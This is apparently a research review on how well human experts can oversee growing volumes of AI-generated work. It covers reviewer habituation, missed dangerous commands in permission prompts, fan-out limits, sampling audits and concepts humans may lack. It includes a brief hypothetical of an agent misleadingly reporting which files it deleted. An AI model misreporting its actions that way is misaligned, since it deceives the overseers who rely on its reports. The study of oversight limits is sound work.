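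This practice takes time away from review. If a trained reviewer has a multiplier of 3 and spends one day in five programming without AI, her multiplier over the whole week falls to 2.4. The practice is worthwhile if she would otherwise lose more than a fifth of her reviewing capacity. Nobody has measured how quickly code reviewers lose this capacity without practice, so it is hard to say how much they need.

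### What EU law requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act also requires the system's provider to design it so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

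These duties were originally due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A broader duty on companies to give their staff enough knowledge of AI took effect in February 2025.

The Act does not require overseers to pass an examination or catch a minimum share of faults. Experience is a poor substitute for such a test. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the EU's data protection supervisor, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Wrong suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience much less accurate. A company could therefore appoint experienced staff, send them on a course and still not know whether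 they can detect the system's faults. It could find out by planting faults and checking whether the staff catch them.

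## What experience adds for people who oversee AI today

Most of the direct evidence on experienced overseers comes from programmers who work with coding agents. Logs record how much work a programmer delegates and how often she steps in, but they rarely include how many faults she misses. That number is needed to calculate how much experience multiplies the work one person can oversee.

### More output for each prompt

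Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people used the coding agent Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked the agent to verify, and whether the user corrected the agent or the reverse. The rating applies only to the task in that session, so a senior engineer asking her first question about Rust counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if she knows exactly which accounting rules a Python script must follow.

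In a typical novice session, each prompt led to about five actions by the agent, such as editing a file or running a command, and about 600 words of output. In a typical expert session, each prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words, more than five times as much output. The difference was much smaller when Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the AI model. Each of the four steps from novice to expert was then associated with 13% more output, which compounds to about 1.6 times as much output for experts as for novices.

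The two figures differ because experts and novices give the agent different tasks. In the invented example below, an expert gets 1.6 times as much output as a novice on both small and large tasks, but the expert spends far more of her sessions on large ones.

| User | Words per prompt, small fix | Words per prompt, large feature | Share of sessions on small fixes | Average words per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
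| Novice | 400 | 2,400 | 90% | 600 |
| Expert | 640 | 3,840 | 20% | 3,200 |

The smaller figure, 1.6, is the better estimate of what expertise adds on a given task, but it could be too low or too high. Experts may choose larger tasks because they can keep track of them, and if so, the controls remove part of the benefit of expertise. Experts may also differ from novices in ways the controls miss, which would make 1.6 too high. Compounding 13% over four steps also assumes that each step has the same proportional effect.

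More output per prompt shows only that experts delegate more, so neither figure measures how much more they can oversee. An expert who receives five times as much output might take five times as long to check it, or might hardly check it at all. Users also made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which files to change, and left the rest to the agent. Faults such as deleting a file that is still in use usually come from the second kind of decision.

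### Success and recovery

Anthropic also compared how sessions ended. A session counted as a verified success if a model judged that the user had achieved her goal and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved work that matched the task, or the user's confirmation. A session was in trouble if it showed clear signs of failure, such as errors, failed tests or a frustrated user. The figures below compare similar tasks.

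| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Experts ran into trouble less often than novices, and the tasks that gave them trouble were worth about twice as much on average as those that gave novices trouble. The two groups were therefore recovering from different problems, and Anthropic's controls may not fully correct for this.

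Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, with little more between intermediate and expert. A working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough to direct the agent well. A programming background mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs.

Finding faults may still require more than intermediate knowledge. As with chick sexing, the last few percentage points of accuracy may take years to gain, and a simple measure of success would miss them. For example, a program can pass its tests and satisfy its user but contain a security flaw that only an expert would notice.

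The ratings may also exaggerate the link between expertise and success. A model rated both from the same transcript, and a user whose session goes smoothly may look more skilled than she is. Correcting the agent counted as a sign of expertise, but this is easier when the agent makes obvious mistakes. Anthropic checked its ratings against automatic records and a stronger model, which agreed on most sessions, but it did not test the users' knowledge independently.

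### Approving and interrupting

A user can supervise Claude Code by approving each action before it happens, or by letting the agent work and interrupting when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people do more of the second as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn is the work the agent does in response to one prompt.)

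Anthropic suggests that experienced users have changed how they supervise, and that some have better instincts about when to step in. But users who approve every action can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. Interruptions would therefore rise as people stopped approving each step, even if they noticed no more problems than before. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with faults. Users were supplying missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

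Interruptions are also only a small part of how people correct an agent. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who agreed to share their logs, most of them using Claude Code. Users interrupted the agent while it was working in 4.5% of turns, but in 45.7% they rejected its work, corrected it or reported a failure after it had stopped.

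Code tended to be safer when people were more involved in writing it. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the user kept. An automatic scanner found about 3.8 times as many security weaknesses per line in this code as in code people wrote themselves, and 3.2 times as many as in code people and agents wrote together. Baumann and colleagues did not assign people to these ways of working, so differences between the projects could explain part of the gap. Scanners also miss many flaws and flag some harmless code.

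Approving actions one at a time doesn't guarantee close attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests but reject 39% of its plans. The high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the requests are for harmless commands. A plan may be easier to judge than a single command because it describes many steps and their purpose. Users may also reject plans because they have changed their minds about what they want.

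To test how closely people read permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. During each session, a request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The test does not give the testers' false-alarm rate. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, the rate at which ordinary users refuse requests, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.8. Radiologists do slightly better after looking at a mammogram for a quarter of a second. The harmful commands were not subtle, so the testers probably failed more from lack of attention than from lack of knowledge.

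Testers also got worse with repetition, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This fits the finding that people miss more targets when targets are rare. It also illustrates how exposure differs from training, since the testers saw dozens of harmless requests without feedback and could easily have learned that approving was safe.

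The testers had less at stake than programmers working on their own projects, who might be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the results to explain why it was replacing most manual approvals with the automatic check. It does not report how more and less experienced testers compared, which would have come closer to measuring a multiplier for experience.

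### How reviewers change over months

Reviewers may also become less attentive over a longer period. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written changes to public software projects, mostly in the first half of 2025. They approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

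The changes did not get smaller over this period. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall. Reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. Yu and colleagues think this suggests that people inspect less out of habit after many good experiences.

But they did not measure the quality of the code, and the agents received updates during the study, so reviewers may not have been paying less attention. If the AI's work improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it and had less to comment on. Reviewers who had gained skill might also have commented less because they no longer raised trivial points.

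Other records, however, suggest that human review of AI-written code has become more common. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the AI-written changes that projects accepted in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, close to the share for human-written changes. Both trends could be real, since projects may review more of their AI code while each reviewer looks at it less closely.

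The comparison with human code also depends on who counts as a reviewer. In 40.1% of AI-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the one who had asked the agent to write it. AI code gets more independent review than human code if that person counts as an independent reviewer, and less if they count as the author. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that such records cannot explain what is happening to review, and turned to programmers' own accounts.

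### What makes AI code slow to review

Researchers gathered 38,709 blog posts, articles and online discussions, and used a language model to sort the claims in a sample of 3,100. They used these claims to build a theory of how AI affects review. The theory describes what programmers believe, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

Reviewers complain most often about the volume of AI code, which makes them either spend more of their day reviewing or skim. Some find reading it for hours more tiring than writing code, and then read less carefully.

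Programmers also say that each AI-written change can take longer to understand, because nobody can explain the reasons for it. A colleague who deletes a temporary file can say that the new version no longer needs it. When an agent gives no reason, the reviewer has to work out what the change was meant to do before she can judge whether it does it. This adds to the load on her working memory, because she has to keep several possible purposes in mind while she reads. If she knows the project well, she can probably rule out most of them quickly, which is one way expertise could increase how much she can oversee.

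AI code tends to look clean and conventional, and programmers report that this makes them approve it faster and miss more. Some say that even senior engineers approve familiar-looking code that has subtle faults, which is the risk of chunking. Reviewers who distrust the code and read every line are slower, but they believe they catch more.

In this theory, review skill grows through careful reading, so a team that skims to keep up gives its members less chance to improve. This fits Shen and Tamkin's finding that programmers with an AI assistant learned less about a new library. Public accounts of AI coding are useful for deciding what to measure, but they cannot show how large any of these effects is. The people who write them are often early adopters, some sell review tools, and language models may have written some of the posts.

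### Recognising AI-written text

Better-controlled evidence exists for a related skill, telling AI-made work from human work. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had people read 300 non-fiction articles, half of them by AI models, and judge whether a human or an AI wrote each one. They never told the readers whether their answers were right.

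On the first 60 articles, four people who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, identified 57% of the AI articles but also mislabeled about 52% of the human ones as AI. Their d′ was about 0.1, barely better than guessing, although they felt confident. Five people who often used the models for writing identified 93% of the AI articles and mislabeled 3 or 4% of the human ones, for a d′ of about 3.2. Over all 300 articles, the majority vote of these five misclassified only one.

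The frequent users had apparently taught themselves to recognise AI writing through their work. Short training has been much less effective, raising people's accuracy to only about 55% in earlier research cited by *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026). Expertise in a text's subject does not seem to be enough either. In one study reviewed in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human-written ones.

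Russell and colleagues did not test anyone before and after they gained experience. One frequent user did almost perfectly in a first trial, and the researchers then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. People who already notice style well may be more likely to take up this kind of work, so experience may not fully explain their accuracy.

The skill could also fail when the AI changed. The articles came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, which are now old. One of the five readers identified at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three rounds, but only 17% of those by o1-pro, which was new at the time. This reader took slang and contractions as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used them often. When the researchers told o1-pro to avoid the usual signs of AI writing, the same reader identified none of its articles. The other four continued to do well, and because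 the five relied on different clues, their majority vote remained almost as accurate.

Tests with the newest models have mostly measured how well software detects AI writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked 72 language models who had written a text. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right about the wording 55% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 94%. On a larger collection, Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly accused one human text out of 9,687. The study did not test people, so it remains unclear how well frequent users would do on the same texts. But a team that only wants to know whether an AI wrote something can now leave that to software.

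### Recognising AI-made faces

Researchers can test training more cleanly with faces, because they can train some people and not others. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary people and super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Participants saw real photographs and faces made by StyleGAN3, an image generator from 2021. Some first had about five minutes of training, in which they saw examples of typical errors, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and then judged ten faces with feedback.

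| Group | AI faces identified | d′ | Time per face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, untrained | 31% | −0.49 | 1.6 s |
| Ordinary, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 3.0 s |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 | 2.2 s |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | 4.3 s |

A negative d′ means that people judged AI faces to be real more often than they did real faces. StyleGAN3's faces tend to be very average, which may make them look familiar. Five minutes of training only brought ordinary people up to the level of guessing, but it made super-recognisers moderately accurate.

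Trained participants also took almost twice as long over each face. The extra time alone probably does not explain their better accuracy, since untrained people who took longer did no better than those who answered quickly. The trained participants had learned what to look for, and checking for it took time. Training can therefore raise accuracy while lowering oversight capacity. If a reviewer learns a new check that doubles her reading time, she catches more faults per piece of work but gets through half as many pieces. Her oversight capacity rises only if she could not have reached the required accuracy without the check, or if practice later makes it fast.

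Training can also help with a wider range of images. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes an experiment in which an expert spent 30 minutes showing analysts patterns in 50 AI-made images and seven real ones. The analysts' accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72% (95% confidence interval about 3 to 15 points). If they made both kinds of error equally often, their d′ rose from about 1.2 to 1.8. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) compared nine earlier experiments on AI-made faces and found little evidence on how well people retain such training.

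People can do well on newer generators even without special training. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that 1,667 people correctly identified 84.7% of portraits made by ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3 and 85.7% of real photographs, for a d′ of about 2.1. They did better on Imagen 3 (88.9%) than on ChatGPT-4o (80.4%), so the difficulty depends partly on the generator. According to the paper, the best AI models now do even better than people.

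These people did far better than Gray's ordinary participants, although the generators were several years newer. The two experiments used different images and people, so the comparison does not show that AI faces have become easier to spot. Greater exposure may also have helped, since the public has seen many more AI images since Gray's experiment. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) describes detection as a moving target, because generators become more realistic while viewers learn new cues.

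### AI-made work and faulty work

An overseer usually knows already that an AI did the work and has to find out whether it is wrong. Suppose a reviewer receives 150 AI-written changes, of which three are faulty. Recognising all 150 as AI-written would not help her find the three. She could have a d′ of 3 for detecting AI authorship and a d′ of 0 for detecting faults.

People recognise AI writing mostly by its style. The frequent users in Russell's study mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%. An AI overuses the same words whether or not an article is correct, so noticing them does not help a reader judge accuracy. The researchers did not check the articles' accuracy, partly because their readers seldom relied on it to decide whether an AI had written them.

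The two skills overlap when a habit of the AI is itself a fault. Some readers noticed quotations that sounded invented because every expert in the article spoke the same way, and an invented quotation is a serious error in a news story. Similarly, a programmer who knows that a model tends to invent function names can use that knowledge to find errors. But an article can also give the wrong date in a natural sentence, and a reader who knows only how AI writing sounds would have no reason to check it.

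## Whether trained attention can keep pace with the volume of AI work

A reviewer gets most of the benefit of training once, as she goes from beginner to expert, but the amount of AI work she has to check can double many times. Even a large improvement would therefore only delay the point at which there is more work than she can check. The length of the delay depends on how long she keeps improving with practice and how fast the work grows.

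### The power law of practice

In 1981 the cognitive scientists Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom gathered data on how people speed up with practice, on tasks ranging from reading upside-down text to proving theorems in geometry. Most of the learning curves had the same shape:

time for attempt N = B × N^(−α)

B is the time the first attempt takes, and α measures how quickly the person learns. Under this power law, every doubling of practice cuts the time by the same proportion, so each further gain takes more practice than the one before.

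Kellman and Kaiser's trainees, for example, cut the time they took to read aircraft instruments by 55% over nine blocks of displays, which took about an hour. If they were following a power law, α was about 0.36. A second 55% cut would then take nine hours of practice in total, and a third would take 81.

A reviewer who practises for the same number of hours every month therefore improves by a smaller percentage each month. If her α were 0.36 and her load doubled every 18 months, her speed would grow faster than the load for about nine months, and after that the load would grow faster.

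In 2000 Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort argued that the power law came from averaging many learners together. Each person might improve exponentially, with every attempt removing a fixed share of the remaining room for improvement, but some would learn faster than others. If so, the average time would drop steeply at first as the fast learners improved, then level off gradually as the slow ones caught up, which looks like a power law. When the three researchers fitted curves to individual learners, the exponential usually fitted better.

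If they are right, a reviewer gets close to her best speed sooner, and further practice adds almost nothing. Under either law, she cannot keep up with a load that grows by a fixed percentage every month.

Both laws describe someone who keeps practising with much the same method. A better method can start a new learning curve, as it did for SF when he began to plan his groups of digits in advance, but someone has to discover each new method.

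### How long a multiplier lasts

If the load doubles every T months, a multiplier of M covers log₂(M) doublings, so

time bought = T × log₂(M)

The best-known doubling time in AI comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. If an overseer's load grew at that pace, a fivefold increase in how much she can oversee would keep up with it for about 8 months.

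However, METR measures the length of the tasks AI can do, not the volume of work people have to review. A model that completes one 20-hour task doesn't necessarily produce more code than one that completes twenty 1-hour tasks. Volume could also grow faster than the time horizon if people run more agents.

METR's time horizon trend seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The time horizons were less certain, because a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3.

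The trend is harder to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than METR's measurements suggest. He finds that estimates extrapolated from those measurements are 33 and 41 times as long as the tasks that OpenAI's and Google's models complete 80% of the time, according to data from inside the two companies.

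### How fast the volume of work is growing

Measurements of volume give longer doubling times. Bodkin and colleagues found that code per regular contributor in open-source projects grew at a rate equivalent to doubling about every 18 months, with an uncertainty range of 14 to 25 months.

The load on reviewers can grow faster than each contributor's output, because more people are contributing. Changes submitted to these projects rose from about 134,000 in the last quarter of 2025 to 285,000 in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, the number of active members, owners and collaborators, who are the most likely reviewers, rose by only 17%. But much of the growth came from projects that had recently become active. In the 332 projects active in every quarter of the study, accepted changes rose by about a sixth between October 2025 and June 2026.

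Changes have also become larger. The average size of human-reviewed changes with no trace of AI grew from about 350 lines in January 2024 to about 600 in June 2026.

People still review most changes. In early 2024, someone other than the author had reviewed about 77% of accepted changes. In June 2026, the share was 79% for changes without traces of AI and 71% for changes with them, a gap that disappears when Bodkin and colleagues give more weight to projects with more contributors. The exception is accounts with at least 300 accepted changes in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026, while their share of all accepted changes rose from about 5% to 15%. For other accounts, the fall in comments per line suggests that people review changes about as often as before but less thoroughly.

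*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of accepted changes per engineer. Ten months later, the firm had nearly reached this goal, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes. Automatic reviewers soon covered more changes than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

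Yet engineers reversed or repaired accepted changes no more often than before. The AI's code may have improved, or the automatic reviewers may have caught faults that people missed. But these figures would not include faults that stay hidden for years.

The number of code changes can understate how much reviewers have to read. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from the company Faros AI showing that teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes and that the average change grew by 154%. Together, these figures imply about five times as much code. Review time rose by 91%.

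The table shows how many months of growth each multiplier would offset at three growth rates. The multipliers of 1.6 and 5 correspond to the differences in output per prompt between experts and novices, which are only a rough guide to how much more an expert can review.

| What is growing | Doubling time | M = 1.6 | M = 5 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks AI can do (METR) | 3.6 months | 2.4 | 8.4 | 12 |
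| Accepted changes per engineer at one company (He and colleagues) | About 10 months | 7 | 23 | 33 |
| Code per regular open-source contributor (Bodkin and colleagues) | About 18 months | 12 | 42 | 60 |

Training therefore looks far more useful against the measured growth in volume than against METR's trend. Three and a half years is long enough to build better tools or change how a team works. But a multiplier of 5 is optimistic, and the growth could speed up.

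Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, extends this arithmetic to teams that keep hiring. The load is the number of items multiplied by the time each one takes to review. If it grows at a yearly rate g, it overtakes the team's capacity after t years, where

(1 + g)^t = s(1 + at)

Here s is the team's starting capacity divided by its load, and a is the share of its original capacity that the team adds each year. Suppose that training gives a team three times the capacity it needs (s = 3) and that the load doubles every 18 months. With no hiring, the load reaches the team's capacity after about 29 months. If the team also adds a fifth of its original size every year (a = 0.2) and trains the new people equally well, this takes about 42 months. If the load instead grew half as fast, at 29% a year rather than 59%, it would take 51 months even with no hiring.

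Naito calls the model an uncalibrated hypothesis, and it applies to work that nobody can check mechanically. But for any load that grows by a steady percentage, training and hiring delay the point where reviewers fall behind by only a limited time, while slowing the growth of what they have to review lightens the load in every later month.

### How many agents one person can supervise

A person who supervises several agents divides her attention among them. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, worked out how many robots one person can operate at once, a number they call fan-out. It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and on the interaction effort, which is roughly how long the person needs each time she attends to it:

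fan-out = neglect time / interaction effort + 1

Suppose a coding agent can work for 20 minutes before someone has to check it, and each check takes 5 minutes. While one agent works, the overseer has time to check four others, so she can supervise five in all. If training halves the time for a check, she can supervise nine. But if each check then involves three times as much reading, it takes 7.5 minutes and she can supervise only three, two fewer than before her training.

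Making agents more independent doesn't solve this problem by itself. If the agents run for 60 minutes instead of 20 and produce three times as much between checks, the trained overseer can again supervise nine. This raises her fan-out, which measures the number of agents and not their output, but she still reads the same number of lines an hour.

The formula gives an upper limit, because each check takes longer when there are more agents. The overseer has to choose which agent to attend to, recall what it was doing, decide what it should do next and tell it. Olsen and Goodrich think recalling the context probably limits fan-out more than anything else, because working memory holds so little. If every additional agent added 15 seconds to each of the trained overseer's 2.5-minute checks, she could supervise about six agents instead of nine. Expertise should help, because someone who recognises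 the state of a project at a glance has less to reconstruct.

Neglect time is also harder to judge for a coding agent than for a simple robot that stops when it meets an obstacle. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that seems effective because it moves quickly towards its target, but it is heading into a dead end and will have to turn back. A coding agent can build on a mistake for hours while its tests keep passing. An overseer who leaves it alone until something looks wrong may overestimate how many agents she can supervise.

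Fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise at once, could help researchers measure a multiplier. Interaction effort is hard to time directly because most of it is thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measured how many robots people could operate and how long the robots stayed active, and calculated the effort from those measurements. If an expert can supervise nine agents and a novice five, and the agents can work alone for 20 minutes, the expert needs 2.5 minutes per check and the novice needs 5. The expert's multiplier is then 2, if both catch the same share of faults.

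### Reviewing plans instead of details

Experts can also cover more work by reading less of it. A reviewer who approves a two-page plan for a 13,000-line change has far less to read. If plans grow more slowly than the code, her load also grows more slowly, and this kind of improvement helps most in Naito's model.

Many reviewers say their reviewing has already shifted towards matters such as design and intent. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Among the 322 who answered questions about how their reviewing had changed, 71% reported this shift and 14% disagreed. More than half said they now spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem.

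Some of the developers Newman and colleagues interviewed welcomed this, because AI tools had already removed minor errors before a person looked at the code. Others had been forced into it by the amount of code they had to review. Developers who used AI to help review code did not report less difficulty keeping up. The tools may still help, since the most overloaded reviewers may be the most likely to use them.

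Reviewing the plan works only if the code follows it. Bodkin and colleagues give an invented example of a team whose software runs many AI experiments and passes the best resulting model on to other teams. The team's leader explains the design correctly and says that the software excludes any experiment that stops early. But the software fills in missing scores with the median of the completed experiments, so an unfinished experiment could win. Reading a plan that matches the leader's explanation would not reveal this fault.

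Reviewers who stop reading details may also gradually lose the knowledge that lets them judge a plan. Half of the developers in the survey said that code review had become less valuable for learning new ways to program, while 28% disagreed.

### Dividing the work among specialists

A team can also give each reviewer only the part she knows best. A specialist has more of the relevant chunks and less to keep track of. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) extends this approach to cases where no single person can judge an AI's whole answer. For example, a cardiologist may not know what illness a patient has but may be sure that it isn't heart disease.

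In their method, an AI answers questions with K possible answers, and each question goes to a randomly chosen specialist who is responsible for one of them. She says only whether that answer is correct. When she rules it out, the researchers record whether the AI had chosen it. A correct AI never chooses an answer that she has ruled out, while a wrong one does so once in K − 1 times on average. If q is the share of these questions on which the AI avoids the rejected answer, its accuracy is

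A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four possible answers and a q of 90%, the AI is right 70% of the time. Each partial judgement carries less information than a full one, so matching the precision of n full judgements when estimating accuracy takes n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) partial ones, where K is the number of possible answers and A is the AI's accuracy. At 70% accuracy, that is about 3.9 times as many with four possible answers and 12.4 times as many with ten. Partial judgements may still be worthwhile if nobody can make the full judgement.

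The method estimates how often the AI is right on average, but it doesn't identify all the wrong answers. Code also has faults that involve more than one specialty. One specialist may approve a line that deletes a temporary file, another may approve code 4,000 lines away that uses the file, and neither may notice the conflict. Someone still has to understand how the parts fit together, and dividing the work more finely gives that person more connections to check.

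### Checking a sample

A team can closely review a random sample of the work instead of reviewing all of it. Bodkin and colleagues propose a form of this, the comprehension audit, for AI companies. Independent auditors choose a piece of research or engineering, which may consist of hundreds of changes, and question the people responsible for it at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, those people have to explain, without help from AI, what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. If they can't, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until they understand it. A group that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything.

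The auditors don't need to examine everything to discover that understanding has broken down. If a share f of all pieces of work would fail, one randomly chosen piece passes with probability 1 − f, and n pieces all pass with probability (1 − f)^n. The probability of finding at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Reaching the same chance takes 44 audits at a failure rate of 10%, and 90 at 5%.

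The number of audits needed depends on the failure rate and hardly at all on the total amount of work. Seventeen audits are as informative about 20,000 pieces of work as about 200, so AI output can keep doubling without requiring more audits. But each audit takes a lot of time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of 22 audits would take auditors about 1,000 hours, or about 45 hours per audit, and nobody has yet run such a trial.

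A sample large enough to find one failure can still miss most of them. If 50 out of 200 pieces of work would fail, 17 audits uncover about four and leave 46 in place. Sampling therefore gives the company a warning to look further, but it does not raise oversight capacity, which depends on the share of faults a person catches.

Random audits are likely to miss rare faults. If one piece of work in 1,000 contains a disastrous flaw, 17 random audits have a 1.7% chance of including it, and reaching 99% would take about 4,600 audits. The formula also assumes that every audit of a failing piece detects the problem. If auditors notice only 80% of failures, the chance of detection in the first example drops from 99% to just under 98%.

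A comprehension audit tests only whether people understand the work, so unsound work can pass. In another invented example, an engineer repeats a test that gave a strange result and reports only the second run, without good reason to drop the first. The team passes because it can explain what it did, and the auditors only recommend more careful analysis.

Bodkin and colleagues suggest that when failures are uncommon, auditors should also look for signs of trouble instead of choosing work only at random. A trained first impression could help them choose, as it helps a radiologist decide which mammograms to read first. If it raised the failure rate among the chosen pieces from 5% to 10%, auditors would need 44 audits instead of 90 to be 99% sure of finding at least one failure. But an expert's first impression draws on faults she has seen before, so she may miss work that is wrong in an unfamiliar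 way.

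## Concepts humans lack, and why they could cancel an expert's advantage

An overseer may find work unfamiliar because the AI that produced it uses concepts that people lack. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) describe human and machine concepts as two sets that only partly overlap.

### Three kinds of unfamiliar work

Some work is unfamiliar only because it combines known ideas in a new way. In Chess960, a chess variant, the back-row pieces start in random order. The rules and strategic ideas stay the same, but memorised openings no longer apply. Such work contains no machine-only concept, but it can still slow an expert down because she has chunks only for the parts, not for their new combination.

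An expert probably keeps much of her advantage when familiar pieces appear in an unfamiliar order. In 1986 Barfield asked programmers to recall a program in its normal order, with its functional blocks shuffled, or with all its lines shuffled. Experts did well even with the blocks shuffled, while programmers of intermediate skill did well only with the normal order. When all the lines were shuffled, the experts did about as badly as the intermediate group.

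Other AI work contains ideas that are new to people but learnable. Schut and colleagues found such concepts in AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, and taught them to four top grandmasters. A learned concept becomes a chunk, so training can close this gap. Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe any machine concept in ordinary words, but the description could be long. An idea that takes a paragraph to state would fill several places in working memory until the overseer had learned it as a single chunk.

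The third possibility is a concept too large or complex for anyone to learn. A rule that depends on 20 yes-or-no features of a program, with no simpler pattern behind it, has 2^20 cases, or about a million. At chunking theory's 8 seconds per chunk, memorising them would take about 2,300 hours. With 30 features, it would take about 270 years without a break. This example is hypothetical, since useful rules are usually more regular and nobody has shown that an AI relies on a concept people could never learn. People cannot yet explain why one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a language model's answer, and this may be the nearest candidate.

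It can be hard to tell whether humans could learn a concept. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol, and went on to win. According to Hewitt and colleagues, people still don't understand the general idea behind the move. It may be beyond human understanding, or perhaps nobody has found a good way to explain it.

When people and machines only partly share a concept, the difference may be harder to notice. In 2017 OpenAI found a single unit in a language model whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues warn that its version of sentiment probably differs from the human one in systematic ways. Or suppose an agent reports that it deleted only files "no longer in use", but it counted any file that no program had opened in the past hour. A reviewer who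 understands every word of the report would still get the wrong idea of which files were deleted.

### The argument

The case that machine-only concepts would cancel an expert's advantage has four premises:

1. An expert's advantage depends on stored patterns that match the material.
2. More capable AI will produce work that departs from those patterns.
3. People cannot learn the new patterns in time, or cannot learn them at all.
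4. Oversight requires comprehension.

If all four premises are true, an expert loses her advantage on the work that matters most. The third premise depends on how well people learn from a stronger AI. The grandmasters' success shows that people can learn at least some of such an AI's concepts, but not that they can learn them quickly enough.

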